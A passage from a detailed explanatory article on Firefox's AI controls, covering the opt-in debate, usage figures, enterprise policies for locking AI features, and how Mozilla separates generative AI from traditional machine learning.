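- The panel the user has just opened must be the chatbot's, because the trigger fires for every tool in the sidebar.
- The user must already have chosen a chatbot, so that the message doesn't cover the screen for choosing one.

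The code that displays the message checks again whether the user has chosen a chatbot, in case a developer has changed the condition while testing. Neither check tests whether the user has blocked Smart Window. A chatbot user who has blocked Smart Window could therefore see an advertisement for it, unless Mozilla adds another condition to the real message or filters the message out elsewhere.

Mozilla's documentation doesn't describe a central filter that stops every AI message when the switch is on. If there isn't one, whoever writes a message has to include a check for whether the user has blocked the feature. For a new feature that inherits its block from the switch, the check has to cover browser.ai.control.default as well as the feature's own preference. Otherwise, Firefox could advertise a feature that the user has already blocked.

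There seem to be no public reports of this happening to someone with the switch on. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because people can dismiss a pop-up in a second and may not remember whether the switch was already on.

### Opt-in or opt-out

Critics call the AI features opt-out because Firefox comes with the Block AI enhancements switch off and keeps showing invitations until the user deals with them. One critic, quoted by Futurism in December 2025, said that if Mozilla couldn't agree on that definition of opt-out, users had no reason to trust the switch to work. In stef's thread, another wrote that the Available setting is "about as bad as" Enabled, because Firefox kept prompting them about AI when they grouped tabs. Lawnmowerman argued that many people lack the time or technical skill to go through the settings, so the people who want AI should have to turn it on.

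A defender in the same thread replied that "Available" already means opt-in. They said that Firefox prompts the user at a relevant moment and downloads nothing until the user agrees, and that the switch only stops these prompts. That last claim is true only for people who haven't accepted any AI features. The defender also said they hate AI and had turned everything off.

The defaults give a different answer for each feature:

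- Image descriptions are opt-in by almost any definition, since they start turned off and have no pop-up.
- Tab group suggestions and key points are opt-in as far as the models go, but the invitations are opt-out.
- The chatbot receives nothing until the user chooses a provider, but its menu item can appear for people who never wanted one.
- Translation is closest to opt-out, because Firefox detects languages and offers to translate without asking first.

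Apart from language detection, the defender is right about what runs, and the critics are right about what appears on the screen. The critics' complaint would be justified if an invitation appeared every time somebody grouped tabs, but one invitation a year would matter little. Mozilla doesn't seem to have published any numbers on how often they appear.

Firefox doesn't block AI features by default, but some press reports got this wrong. TechSpot wrote that all AI features are disabled by default in Firefox 148, then told readers how to turn on the switch that blocks them. The statement is nearly right if "disabled" means that no model runs until the user accepts it, but readers could easily conclude that Firefox comes with everything blocked. One of Mozilla's automated tests, newer than version 148, checks that neither the switch nor any of the five features counts as blocked when the user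 hasn't changed anything.

The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* wrongly reported that everyone who hadn't used the controls "left everything on". Most of those people probably have four of the five features set to Available, with no model downloaded.

### A choice at first start

Several people in stef's thread wanted Firefox to ask users whether they want AI. Alarm-Siren suggested asking on a new installation whether AI features should be available or blocked by default, and possibly which ones the user wants. lele1 would leave everything off and show a single pop-up offering to turn it on. c0d3h4x0r proposed one setting for whether AI may collect and use data about the user's browsing. It would be set to "no" by default, and every other AI setting would be greyed out until the user changed it. The wording about data collection suits the chatbot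 better than the on-device features.

Later comments in stef's thread proposed letting users choose between enabling AI features and keeping Firefox "AI-free", with no prompts afterwards. One of these comments also recommended a games website, so their number may overstate the demand. The idea is still good, because users could choose before they saw the first invitation to use AI.

Mozilla doesn't appear to have replied to it. stef answered other questions in the thread, but not this one.

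If Firefox asked about AI during setup, new users would have to decide about features they had never seen, and existing users would miss the question unless Firefox also asked it after an update. But Mozilla has benefited from a similar question in the European Union, where phones have to show a screen asking people which browser they want. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era*, Mozilla reported more than six million new installations through that screen and said those users were five times as likely as others to stay with their choice.

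### The switch's name

The word "enhancements" implies that the AI features improve Firefox, which many people who use the switch dispute. In stef's thread, PurpleRaccoon put the word in quotation marks and Tony2077 suggested "AI features" instead, though nobody argued the point at length.

Tony2077 also disliked "Block", but for the opposite reason, saying it made features that come with Firefox sound like advertisements. samuelitooooo found it odd to turn something on to turn AI off, and preferred a switch named "Enable AI enhancements" that is off by default.

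Mozilla explained on Mastodon why it chose "Blocked" but doesn't seem to have defended "enhancements". Its executives don't always use the switch's official name. In his August essay, Enzor-DeMeo calls the switch "the infamous 'Kill Switch'" and writes about turning off "AI features".

"AI features" would probably have been the better name. It is neutral, and Mozilla already uses it in most of its help pages.

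### The 1% and the 3%

Enzor-DeMeo wrote in August 2026 that "almost nobody used" the controls. In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features.

The Next Web reported that he had already given both figures to the technology site CNET by mid-June. Either the shares barely changed over the summer or he reused the earlier numbers.

He didn't say what the percentages are based on. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the 1% covers mobile and desktop, but Mozilla released the mobile controls only on 19 May. If the figure counts everyone who uses Firefox on a phone, it includes many people who had had the switch for less than a month by the time of the interview, and would understate the share on desktop.

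The Next Web puts Firefox's audience at around 200 million people a month. If that is right, 1% is about two million people and 3% is about six million, and even two million is a lot of people to call almost nobody. By comparison, Firefox's free built-in VPN, which hides a user's browsing from their internet provider, had 1.5 million sign-ups in June, about a month after its launch, and Varma called it probably Mozilla's most successful feature in a couple of years. The comparison is not quite fair to the VPN, which was newer and required people to sign up.

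### What Mozilla counts

Firefox 149 records changes to the switch and the individual menus, and it also reports whether the switch is on and whether each feature is blocked, according to Debian's copy of *metrics.yaml*, one of Firefox's lists of usage statistics. Mozilla could therefore count either the people who have the switch on now or everyone who has ever turned it on, and Enzor-DeMeo's wording fits both. Tom1306 wrote in stef's thread that they turn the chatbot on when they need it and block it again afterwards. A count based on current settings would include people like them as blocking a feature only on some days.

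"Completely" is also ambiguous. In Mozilla's test, the switch is still recorded as on after a user turns it on and then enables tab group suggestions, so the 1% may include people who kept a feature or two. Some of the 3% may have blocked every feature from its own menu without touching the switch.

In a March 2026 copy of Mozilla's code, Firefox records the switch as on based only on the browser.ai.control.default preference. The 1% therefore excludes people who turned AI off in about:config before version 148 and saw no reason to use the switch as well. They were probably among the users who cared most about turning AI off.

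The figures also leave out people who have told Firefox not to send usage data. A commenter in stef's thread, who leaves data collection on for this reason, called it ironic that technical users turn it off and then don't show up in the statistics Mozilla uses to make decisions. Suppose *u* is the share of users who have turned data collection off, and *b* is the share of those people who have turned on the switch. If 1% of everyone else has turned it on, the true share is:

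(1 − u) × 1% + u × b

Mozilla hasn't given *u* or *b* with its figures, so the values in this example are invented. If 10% of users send no data and half of them have turned on the switch, the true share is 5.9%. If all of them have, it is 10.9%. Missing data could make the published 1% several times too low, but the group sending no data would have to be very large for the true share to be a majority. The same commenter had imagined Mozilla seeing more than 80% of its users turn AI off.

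### Why so few people used the switch

The figures don't show how many of the people who asked for a kill switch went on to use it. The Next Web suggests that most of them either didn't follow through or found some of the features useful enough to keep. But two million people is far more than the number who complained in public, so every complainer could have turned on the switch and the total would still be around 1%.

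Indifference explains more, since most people seem to have neither blocked anything nor tried the sidebar chatbot, which was in Firefox well before AI controls. According to Fast Company Middle East, Varma said that just 5% of users had tried the chatbot. If the 1% and the 3% don't overlap, about 4% of users have blocked something, nearly as many as have tried the chatbot. People who don't use Firefox in English also get fewer of the features, so they have less to be annoyed by.

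Some people would use the switch but don't know about it. Firefox doesn't ask about AI at first start, and the controls have their own page in the settings, which many people never open. Varma says people stay with Chrome or Safari because nobody has a reason to question a default that is good enough. The same habit would keep people from opening AI controls.

The count leaves out people who switched browsers, who may include the strongest opponents of AI. In stef's thread, TamagoSensei posted the command for removing Firefox from a Linux computer and wrote, "I don't want a toggle, I want it out." Another commenter said the controls had made Firefox their preferred browser. Both groups are probably small compared with Firefox's 200 million users.

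The least supported explanation is that the other 96% like AI in their browser. Enzor-DeMeo calls that reading a mistake, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American adults weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Most of the gap is probably due to people being indifferent or not knowing about the switch. Mozilla could test this by publishing how many people have opened the AI controls page. If half of them went on to block something, that would suggest the 1% figure is low partly because few people have found the controls.

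Enzor-DeMeo also wrote that most people valued features such as translation, and that people were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI. He gave no figures for individual features. The pattern is plausible, but people may block a feature for other reasons. Someone who blocks key points, for instance, may only be tired of opening link previews by accident.

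## Locking the AI controls on managed computers

The Block AI enhancements switch is a personal setting, so whoever turns it on can also turn it off. According to Mozilla's help pages, users can change their mind about a feature at any time. That is fine on a personal laptop, but an employer needs a setting that users can't reverse if it doesn't want staff pasting customer records into a chatbot, as does a school that wants pupils to work without AI.

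Administrators can lock Firefox's AI controls with enterprise policies, which they write once and apply to any number of computers. According to Mozilla's *Enterprise Policies*, the rules can come from Group Policy (Windows' system for configuring many computers), a management service such as Microsoft Intune, or a text file named policies.json. Firefox applies them when it starts. A policy can also lock a preference so that users can't change it in the settings or in about:config.

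### What administrators could lock in version 148

When Mozilla released AI controls, it had no policy that matched them. The closest was GenerativeAI, introduced four months earlier, on 14 October 2025 (Mozilla, *Firefox 144 release notes for enterprise admins*, 2025). That policy had separate options for the chatbot, link previews and tab groups, and another that locked them. Only the chatbot option worked on the extended support release (ESR), a slower-changing edition of Firefox for organisations.

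A month later Mozilla added an option "to enable or disable all generative AI features", according to its *Firefox 145 release notes for enterprise admins* (2025). The same update fixed the chatbot option, which had left generative AI in the page's right-click menu.

The preferences listed in Mozilla's *GenerativeAI* policy belong to the chatbot, key points and tab group suggestions. The policy didn't cover page translation or image descriptions in PDFs, and it didn't set the Block AI enhancements switch. An administrator could therefore turn off every feature the policy covered and still leave two of the five features in AI controls working.

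Administrators noticed the gap, which the maintainer called "a conscious decision by me" in Mozilla's *Policy templates for Firefox 148 and Firefox ESR 140.8*. Extending the policy would have turned off all existing AI and machine learning features, and the maintainer wasn't sure organisations wanted that. The worry was reasonable, because a company that had used GenerativeAI to remove the chatbot could have lost page translation in a routine update without anyone there choosing that.

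Administrators who wanted everything off had to combine several policies. For translation, they could use the TranslateEnabled policy, available since Firefox 126. If an organisation only dislikes the pop-up panel, Mozilla's *TranslateEnabled* page suggests setting browser.translations.automaticallyPopup to false and leaving translation on.

Image descriptions had no policy of their own, so the maintainer suggested the general-purpose Preferences policy, which can set and lock individual preferences. It needed two entries:

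- browser.ai.control.pdfjsAltText, locked at "blocked"
- pdfjs.enableAltText, locked at false

The first makes AI controls show the feature as Blocked, and the second turns the feature off. It isn't clear whether locking them this way also deletes a model already downloaded.

Mac administrators arrived at much the same combination. In *Mozilla Firefox* (2026), on the forum of Jamf, whose software manages Apple devices, Jared_Y posted a configuration that controlled three features with GenerativeAI and the other two with locked preferences. Jared_Y advised putting all the settings into one configuration profile, because Firefox had ignored some of them when they were spread over several.

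That configuration may not block translation. It locks browser.ai.control.translations but not browser.translations.enable, and in Mozilla's April 2026 code, which is later than version 148, only the second preference determines whether translation works. The settings page could show Blocked while Firefox still offered to translate pages. Jared_Y reported that the configuration worked, but TranslateEnabled would have been safer.

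### The AIControls policy

The replacement came from Bug 2019983, *Introduce a new policy that maps directly to the AI controls*. In it, mkaply proposed a policy that would match the settings page feature by feature, also control the switch, and take precedence over the older policies for translation and generative AI.

Mozilla withdrew the first version of the code because it broke automated tests, and the policy missed Firefox 149, released on 24 March 2026. Mozilla's *Policy templates for Firefox 149 and Firefox ESR 140.9* told administrators to expect the policy in about two weeks. mkaply reported "pushback from enterprise folks" about the delay and asked to add the policy to a minor update, rating the risk as medium because the change renamed some functions in AI controls. The policy arrived in version 149.0.2 and reached the ESR in version 153. The previous ESR was based on version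 140, which is older than AI controls.

The table compares what administrators could use in version 148 with the keys, or named entries, in AIControls.

| Item | Policy in version 148 | Key in AIControls |
|---|---|---|
| Block AI enhancements switch | None | Default |
| Page translation | TranslateEnabled | Translations |
| Image descriptions in PDFs | Preferences, as a workaround | PDFAltText |
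| Tab group suggestions | GenerativeAI | SmartTabGroups |
| Key points in link previews | GenerativeAI | LinkPreviewKeyPoints |
| Sidebar chatbot | GenerativeAI | SidebarChatbot |
| Smart Window | Not yet released | SmartWindow |
| On-device speech recognition | Not yet released | SpeechRecognition |
| Custom widgets | Not yet released | CustomWidgets, from version 162 |

The SmartWindow key controls the assistant that reads pages and sends questions to Mozilla's servers. Mozilla's policy page describes the key as controlling "AI-powered window arrangement features", which an administrator could easily take to mean something that tidies windows. An organisation worried about confidential data should look at SmartWindow and SidebarChatbot first.

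Each key can be set to "available" or "blocked", which mean the same as they do in AI controls. There is no "enabled" value, so an administrator can offer a feature to staff but can't opt them in.

Each key also has a Locked option. If it is true, the user can't change the setting. Most administrators will want to use it to keep a feature blocked, but according to comments in Mozilla's April code, a policy can also force a feature on and prevent the user from changing it. If an employer locks translation at "available", an employee who wants no AI can turn on the Block AI enhancements switch, and Firefox will block everything except translation. An organisation that only means to permit a feature should leave it unlocked.

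The Default key applies to any listed feature without its own entry, and it matters most for features added after the administrator wrote the policy. *Mozilla Firefox* (Heitbrink, 2026) includes a script, published in May, that blocks and locks all the keys then available through Group Policy. The script omits SpeechRecognition and CustomWidgets, but it also sets Default, so computers that use it should still block both features. Without Default, the administrator would have to watch for new keys and add each one.

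Heitbrink's script also sets the older GenerativeAI policy. This is redundant but harmless on current versions of Firefox, and it still helps on computers running versions older than 149.0.2.

The precedence rule can have unexpected effects in an organisation with old policies in place. If a company turned off translation with TranslateEnabled and later adds AIControls with Translations set to "available", translation should come back, because mkaply describes the newer policy as taking precedence. It is less clear what happens if the company sets only Default to "available", without an entry for Translations. Adding that entry avoids the ambiguity.

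Switching from GenerativeAI to AIControls may also change link previews. GenerativeAI changes only the preference for opting in to key points, and a tester of the version 148 beta found that the preview cards still worked while that policy was in force. AIControls changes browser.ml.linkPreview.enabled, which controls the whole card. An organisation that wants the cards without the AI could probably leave LinkPreviewKeyPoints at "available" and use the Preferences policy to lock browser.ml.linkPreview.optin at false.

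### Blocking everything except translation

An office might want no AI in its browsers but have staff who read foreign suppliers' websites. Its policies.json file, written in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, could contain the following.

```json
{
  "policies": {
    "AIControls": {
      "Default": {
        "Value": "blocked",
        "Locked": true
      },
      "Translations": {
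        "Value": "available",
        "Locked": false
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The Default entry blocks every feature and locks that setting. The Translations entry overrides it for translations. On Windows and Linux, the administrator puts the file in a folder named "distribution" inside the folder where Firefox is installed and restarts Firefox.

Based on Mozilla's documentation and its April code, a member of staff who opens AI controls should then see this:

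| Item in AI controls | What the user sees | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block AI enhancements switch | On | No |
| Page translation | Available | Yes, to Blocked and back |
| All other features | Blocked, with the menu greyed out | No |

In the rest of the browser, Firefox still offers to translate foreign-language pages, but the chatbot, tab group suggestions and link previews are gone.

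If the administrator changed Locked to false in the Default entry, the features would start blocked but staff could allow them. That might suit an organisation that has no objection to AI but would rather people chose it deliberately. It is also close to what several testers asked Mozilla to do for everyone.

A complete lock can block features that some staff need. An employee who uses the suggested alt text to make PDFs accessible can't turn it back on, because the lock prevents users from making exceptions. The administrator can add a PDFAltText entry like the one for translation, but someone has to ask for it.

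Mozilla's documentation has a second example, which blocks and locks only the sidebar chatbot and Smart Window. It leaves Default unset, so users still control the other features. This is probably the better policy for an organisation worried about data leaks. The other original features use on-device models, so blocking them does little to protect confidential documents. Blocking translation could even lead staff to use a translation website instead.

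### Checking the result

The about:policies page lists the policies that Firefox has applied and any errors it found in them. If AIControls doesn't appear there, the file may be in the wrong folder or contain a typo, or Firefox may be older than 149.0.2. On a Mac, the administrator also has to turn on policy support with the EnterprisePoliciesEnabled setting.

The next place to check is AI controls, where the locked menus should be greyed out, but this check isn't enough on its own. When Mozilla tested the older policies on the version 148 beta, the features they covered were blocked, but the settings didn't show this consistently. The tab group setting was visible and disabled, while the settings for translation and key points had disappeared. It is more serious when a feature stays available despite the policy, as happened with the first version of GenerativeAI, which left a chatbot item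 in the right-click menu. An administrator should therefore test the features directly by right-clicking a page, opening the sidebar, holding the mouse button down on a link and adding an image to a PDF.

Firefox applies policies every time it starts, so the administrator in the example should also check that a user's choice for an unlocked feature survives a restart. To do this, they can set translation to Blocked as an ordinary user, restart the browser and confirm that it is still Blocked.

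A policies.json file applies to only one installation of Firefox, so a second copy in another folder won't read it. Group Policy stores its rules in the Windows registry, a central database of settings that every ordinary copy of Firefox on the computer checks. Group Policy is therefore the stronger method on computers where people can install their own software, although neither method affects other browsers.

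### What the policy doesn't reach

The largest gap is on phones. eWeek reported in September 2026 that Mozilla's public documentation for Android and iOS described AI controls only as a user setting and mentioned no equivalent of the AIControls policy. Mozilla tells Android users they can turn AI features back on at any time, and the app appears to give employers no way to prevent this.

On Android, organisations seem unable to manage any Firefox settings, including the AI controls. In an older support thread, *Firefox on android*, anil asked whether companies could configure the app with mobile device management, the software organisations use to control phones. Mike Kaply of Mozilla replied that Firefox on Android didn't support it. That still seems to be the case. In a request on Mozilla's suggestions site, an administrator named derITleeer wrote that Group Policy works well for their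 more than 250 Windows computers, but that around 200 Android phones have to be set up by hand, and again after every reset or replacement. The administrator also had no simple way to verify that all the phones matched. Mozilla had marked the request as a new idea and opened it to votes.

To block AI enhancements on phones, an organisation has to turn on the switch on each one and ask people to leave it on. If that isn't enough, it has to use a different browser on its phones, and derITleeer warned that the lack of central management was pushing companies towards Chrome and Edge.

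The other gap is extensions that call outside AI services, which neither AIControls nor the switch stops. Administrators can close this gap with separate policies. Mozilla's *Firefox policy reference* lists ExtensionSettings, which manages all aspects of extensions. An example configuration in the Jamf thread uses it to block every extension except the ad blocker uBlock Origin, which it installs automatically. A list of approved extensions is more work to maintain, but it is more reliable than trying to identify every extension that uses AI.

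The same reference lists WebsiteFilter, which blocks websites. A school that has removed the sidebar chatbot could use WebsiteFilter to block the chatbots' own sites in Firefox. Pupils could still reach them in another browser unless the school's network blocks them too.

Two more policies, UserMessaging and DisableFirefoxStudies, can help with promotional pop-ups. Mozilla recommends them for public kiosks, where together they stop Firefox from showing recommendations, introductions to new features and experiments. The switch may not filter out every message about AI, so an administrator who wants no promotional pop-ups could set both policies. UserMessaging can also turn off Firefox Labs, which turns off custom widgets too.

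## Where Mozilla draws the line between generative AI and traditional machine learning

Firefox's AI controls don't cover all the machine learning in the browser. Mozilla says in its support article that the controls are for tools that produce "summaries, name suggestions, or other AI-driven outputs". They leave out traditional machine learning, which classifies, ranks or personalizes. For example, a search engine ranks pages, and a news feed personalizes its stories by learning what somebody likes to read.

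Mozilla's article also distinguishes generative AI from traditional machine learning by saying that it is recent and uses "large-scale models". Neither description fits Firefox's own features very well. The translation model in Mozilla's Portuguese test is 17 MB, tiny compared with a chatbot's model, and translation reached Firefox before some of the machine learning that the controls leave out. Mozilla was still using the same wording in June 2026.

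The useful part of the rule is therefore what a system does. The controls should cover a system that writes something, but not one that only sorts things that already exist. This distinction isn't exact, because autocomplete, which Mozilla gives as an example of decades-old technology, also produces text.

### Features the controls leave out

Someone who turns on the Block AI enhancements switch might be surprised that four features close to AI still work.

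Firefox's ordinary history search looks for the typed words in page titles and addresses, while semantic history search looks for pages with a related meaning. *Try out the new 'Semantic History Search' feature and share feedback here!* gives the example of a basketball fan who has visited NBA.com. An ordinary search for "basketball" wouldn't find the site, because the word isn't in its title or address.

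The steps below come from copies of Mozilla's source code from March and April 2026, which are newer than version 148.

1. Firefox takes up to 10,000 pages from the user's history, starting with those they visit most often and most recently.
2. It turns each page's title and description into an embedding and stores it on the computer.
3. When at least half of the pages have embeddings, Firefox begins turning what the user types in the address bar into an embedding too.
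4. It suggests pages with similar embeddings, ranked by cosine similarity. The default cut-off is a cosine distance of 0.6, which means a similarity of at least 0.4.

The feature requires English menus, a computer with enough memory and processor cores, and a user in one of seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and the Philippines. Mozilla turned it on for test versions in Firefox 145, according to Mozilla's *Enable Semantic History Search in Nightly and Beta*. It is less clear how many people with the ordinary version have it. In the March code, the feature stays off unless its preference is set to true, which Mozilla can do remotely.

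In the April code, the feature works only if history suggestions are on, so users can stop it by unchecking "Browsing history" in Settings > Search. This also removes ordinary history suggestions. To remove only the search by meaning, they can set places.semanticHistory.featureGate to false in about:config. Firefox then deletes the stored embeddings after a restart.

Setting browser.ml.enable to false turns off the feature as well, so the old preference stops something that the new switch misses.

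Firefox's address bar combines suggestions from the user's history, bookmarks and open tabs with others from the search engine, Mozilla and Mozilla's partners, some of whom pay. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*, users in the United States get suggestions from Mozilla's servers by default, and Firefox sends those servers what they type as they type it. The text goes through Oblivious HTTP, which uses encryption and a relay so that Mozilla doesn't see which IP address it came from.

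At least some of these suggestions seem to depend on machine learning. All Things How's *How to Kill Every AI Feature in Firefox for Good* lists a preference for them, browser.urlbar.quicksuggest.mlEnabled. Most people won't need it, because each type of suggestion has its own checkbox in Settings > Search, such as "Retrieve suggestions from Mozilla as you type" (Mozilla, *Customize Firefox Suggest settings*).

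Mozilla's staff choose the **stories on the new tab page** with the help of "custom machine learning tools", according to Mozilla's *New Tab page in Firefox*. Mozilla's *Recommended stories on the Firefox New Tab page* explains that most recommendations come from a general list. Mozilla has also been introducing personalised stories, starting in the United States. For example, if somebody often opens stories about cycling, Firefox shows more of them.

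Firefox learns these interests on the user's computer, and only from what the user does with the stories, not from other browsing. Before it requests suitable articles from Mozilla's servers, it makes its summary of the user's interests more general and adds random noise, so that nobody can reliably work out one person's interests from it.

To turn this off, users open a new tab, click the customize icon at the bottom right and uncheck "Personalized stories based on your activity", according to Mozilla's *Control Firefox New Tab personalization*. Mozilla's machine learning tools may still have helped choose the stories that remain. Users who object can turn off Stories in the same place.

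To search the web with an image, the user right-clicks it and selects "Search image with Google Lens", and Firefox opens the image in Google Lens in a new tab. Google Lens can identify objects, find similar pictures and translate text in the image, according to Mozilla's *Search the web via images in Firefox with Google Lens*.

The visual search menu item appears only if Google is the default search engine, so choosing a different one removes it. People who want to keep Google can set browser.search.visualSearch.featureGate to false instead. Mozilla's *VisualSearchEnabled* describes a policy that administrators have been able to use for this since version 144.

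All Things How treats history search, address bar suggestions and visual search as AI features, so Mozilla's rule doesn't match everybody's idea of AI. The guide suggests searching about:config for ".ml." to find new preferences, but that search would miss all three features because none of their preference names contains that string.

### The launch features compared

The table applies Mozilla's rule to what each launch feature does. Tab group suggestions have two rows because they use two models for different jobs.

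| Feature | What the model does | Writes new content? | Where it runs | Side of Mozilla's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page translation | Writes the page's text in another language | Yes | User's computer | Generative |
| Image descriptions in PDFs | Writes a sentence about an image | Yes | User's computer | Generative |
| Tab group suggestions: name | Writes a name of one to three words | Yes | User's computer | Generative |
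| Tab group suggestions: other tabs | Helps score how well each open tab fits the group | No | User's computer | Traditional |
| Key points in link previews | Writes up to three sentences about a page | Yes | User's computer | Generative |
| Sidebar chatbot | Answers questions and follows instructions | Yes | Provider's servers | Generative |

The rule fits every row except the choice of tabs, which AI controls cover even though it writes nothing.

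### Choosing tabs for a group

When Firefox suggests tabs for a group, it classifies each open tab as belonging to the group or not. But Mozilla writes that it uses "generative AI" to suggest related tabs, and in the sentence before, it uses "generative ML" for the model that names the group. Mozilla doesn't explain the difference between the two terms and probably doesn't intend one. If it does, the labels look reversed, since only the naming model generates anything.

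History search makes this harder to defend, because it works in much the same way as tab comparison, yet AI controls cover only one of the two. In both features, Firefox turns page titles into embeddings and looks for a high cosine similarity. When Mozilla began testing history search in 2025, it used a model from the all-MiniLM family, as tab comparison does. By March 2026 the code used a different kind of embedding, but the principle was the same.

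The most likely explanation is that Mozilla classifies whole features rather than the models inside them. Users see the suggested name and the suggested tabs as one feature, and would find it odd if a block removed the name but left the tabs. Make Tech Easier's *How to Disable On-Device AI Models in Firefox to Enhance Privacy* shows that Firefox lists the two models separately among its downloads. Mozilla could therefore let users control them separately, but few people would want another menu for this.

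Translation has a similar mixture, because its language detector, CLD2, is a classifier.

Sorting by feature is sensible, but it doesn't explain why history search has no setting. One possible reason is that its results look like any other address bar suggestion, while tab group suggestions come with a visible invitation to try AI. For someone who dislikes AI processing their data, that is a poor reason to omit a setting, because history search uses thousands of pages from months of browsing, far more than the few open tab titles used for tab suggestions.

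Mozilla's March 2026 code for Smart Window uses the same history search component as the address bar. Blocking Smart Window stops its assistant from searching history this way, but the address bar still can.

### Is translation generative AI?

Mozilla's support article calls translation generative, as did stef, who listed it as "generative translation of webpage content" when testing opened. But Enzor-DeMeo calls it machine learning in his August essay and contrasts it with features that "felt closer to generative AI".

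These descriptions don't strictly contradict each other. Enzor-DeMeo writes in the same essay that generative AI is a subset of machine learning, so translation could be both. He defines generative AI as creating "new, often derivative content", and a translation fits that definition well because it is a new text derived from an old one. Firefox's translation model also generates its output one token at a time, like the models for key points and group names.

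The support article is technically right, but Enzor-DeMeo is probably right about how translation feels to the people who use it. A translator is supposed to add nothing to what the author meant, whereas a summariser has to choose what matters.

In January 2026 Mozilla had not yet decided whether the switch should cover translation. In *Firefox uses on-device downloaded-on-demand ML models for privacy-preserving translation*, firefoxwebdevs polled Mastodon users on the question, explaining that a meeting about the switch's design had left the team somewhat unsure. The post noted that the translation models aren't large language models and that Mozilla trained them on open data.

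Several people replied that the switch should cover everything, as long as users could easily turn translation back on. One suggested adding a checkbox beside the switch, ticked by default, to include machine learning. Another, who doesn't speak Swedish, relied on Firefox's translation feature to read government websites and couldn't see why anyone would group translation with chatbots.

Somebody also challenged the claim about open data after following the links in Mozilla's documentation to ParaCrawl, a collection of web text whose website says its makers don't own the text. People who object to large language models because companies trained them on other people's writing could object to the translation models for the same reason, even though these are far smaller.

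Mozilla chose what those replies had asked for.

### Other places to draw the line

The table shows what some simpler rules would cover. It considers only the launch features and the four features described above.

| Possible line | Launch features it would cover | Excluded features it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new content | All except choosing tabs for a group | None of Firefox's own |
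| Sending content to a server | Sidebar chatbot | Visual search, suggestions fetched while typing, and arguably personalised stories |
| Using a large language model | Sidebar chatbot, perhaps key points | None of Firefox's own |
| Using any machine learning | All | All four, at least in part |

Mozilla's rule has a drawback for people whose main concern is privacy, because it doesn't separate on-device from server processing. AI controls cover all five launch features, although four of them keep the text or image they work on inside the computer. The controls leave out the address bar, which by default sends what people type to their search engine and, in the United States, to Mozilla as well. Someone who turns on the switch to stop Firefox sending their data anywhere may also want to check Settings > Search.

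But many objections to AI have nothing to do with servers, so a line based on where a model runs would not address them. In Jon's thread, Osmose wrote that history search had to be opt-in because they wouldn't consent to a model processing their data, "even locally". Another user asked how much energy it had taken to train the model.

It would also put Shake to Summarize on different sides of the line for different iPhone users, and the sidebar chatbot on a different side for anyone who runs a local model. A setting that appeared or disappeared depending on the hardware would be hard to explain.

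Nobody has agreed how large a language model must be to count as "large", so it would be hard to draw the line at large language models, though that might be more natural because they are what most people in these arguments seem to dislike. In its privacy notice, Mozilla calls the models behind translation and image descriptions "small language models", and Jon called the one behind history search a "small language model". The model that writes key points has about 23 times as many weights as the Portuguese translation model, but its developers market it as small too.

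A rule that exempted small models would therefore be a poor fit for key points. Of Firefox's on-device features at launch, key points works most like a chatbot, because it uses a general-purpose model that follows a written instruction. Hardly anyone who wanted an AI kill switch would be satisfied if it left key points on.

Some people in the Mastodon thread preferred a line based on how much the machine adds. cassidy was happy for software to work out which keys they had meant to press and to improve photos from a tiny camera, but not to rephrase their writing or invent details in photos. A similar intuition separates translation from summaries, but this line would be difficult to turn into a setting because a bad translation can also invent details.

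### Waterfox's position

Alex Kontos, who builds the Waterfox browser from Firefox's code, has tried to draw the line at large language models. In *No AI\* Here*, Kontos (2025) responded to Mozilla's "modern AI browser" announcement the day it appeared and promised that Waterfox wouldn't include them. Translation could stay because Kontos considered its Bergamot models transparent and auditable, and large language models "black boxes".

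That argument is fairly weak, because nobody can read a translation model's reasoning from its weights either. A day later, Kontos put it differently in an added note, expressing more trust in browser models with a single purpose and somewhat verifiable output than in general-purpose models with broad access to someone's browsing, whether or not both are neural networks.

The revised version is better, but its test of what a model can access is more useful than its test of whether people can verify the output. Most people translate a page because they can't read the original, so they can't check the translation. They can check key points more easily, by opening the page. Firefox's translation model receives only the text it has to translate, while an assistant such as Smart Window can draw on open tabs and browsing history. Key points are fairly harmless by the access test, since the model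 gets only a few sentences from one page.

Waterfox's *LLM Usage Memorandum* (January 2026) made this distinction a policy. Waterfox doesn't include large language models by default, but users can add outside AI services through extensions.

Some Waterfox users then wanted a browser without any AI. In September, Kontos (2026) rejected this in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, pointing out that spam filters, spellcheckers, dictation and route planners rely on decades of AI research. Kontos also argued that a complete ban would hurt disabled people, who benefit from image descriptions and other accessibility tools.

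Some of those users also seemed to want Waterfox to drop any code that a language model had helped produce. Kontos called that impossible because language models have had some involvement in every major browser engine. According to Kontos, the models had found more than 423 security bugs in Firefox alone. Mozilla's AI controls cover the features people use, not the tools Mozilla's developers use to build the browser, and no setting could remove the effects of those tools after the fact.

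### The case for covering more

Mozilla's switch blocks translation, which Kontos would exempt. The best argument for Mozilla's broader line is that blocking too much harms users much less than blocking too little. If the switch blocks something a user wants, they can open a menu and choose Available. If it misses something they don't want, they have to find out that the feature exists and then find its setting, which may be in about:config. They may also stop trusting the switch.

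A broad block with exceptions also means Mozilla doesn't have to settle what AI is. On the day of the release, josh (2026), who isn't a fan of Firefox's new AI features, praised this arrangement in *Appreciating the nuance in configuration* and gave translation as the example of a feature to turn back on.

The broader line disadvantages people who don't realise what they are blocking. Elizabeth, the support forum user, couldn't tell from the switch's name that she would lose page translation. That is a good reason to explain the switch better, but not to narrow what it covers.

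By the same argument, Mozilla should probably include history search in AI controls. It is newer than translation, depends on a language model and builds its own database from the user's browsing. Its only separate off switch is in about:config, the page that AI controls were meant to help people avoid. Mozilla can leave it out under the rule about ranking, but adding a sixth menu at launch would have taken very little work.

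Adding every system that ranks or personalizes to the AI controls would make less sense. Including the order of address bar suggestions, for example, would make it harder for people to find the settings they came for, and many ranking and personalization systems already have an ordinary checkbox elsewhere.

### AI from other companies

Mozilla also excludes features that other companies control, including those on websites and search engines, whether or not they are generative. This exclusion has confused people from the beginning. FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off ai features* (2026) says its writer first thought the controls would turn off AI on websites.

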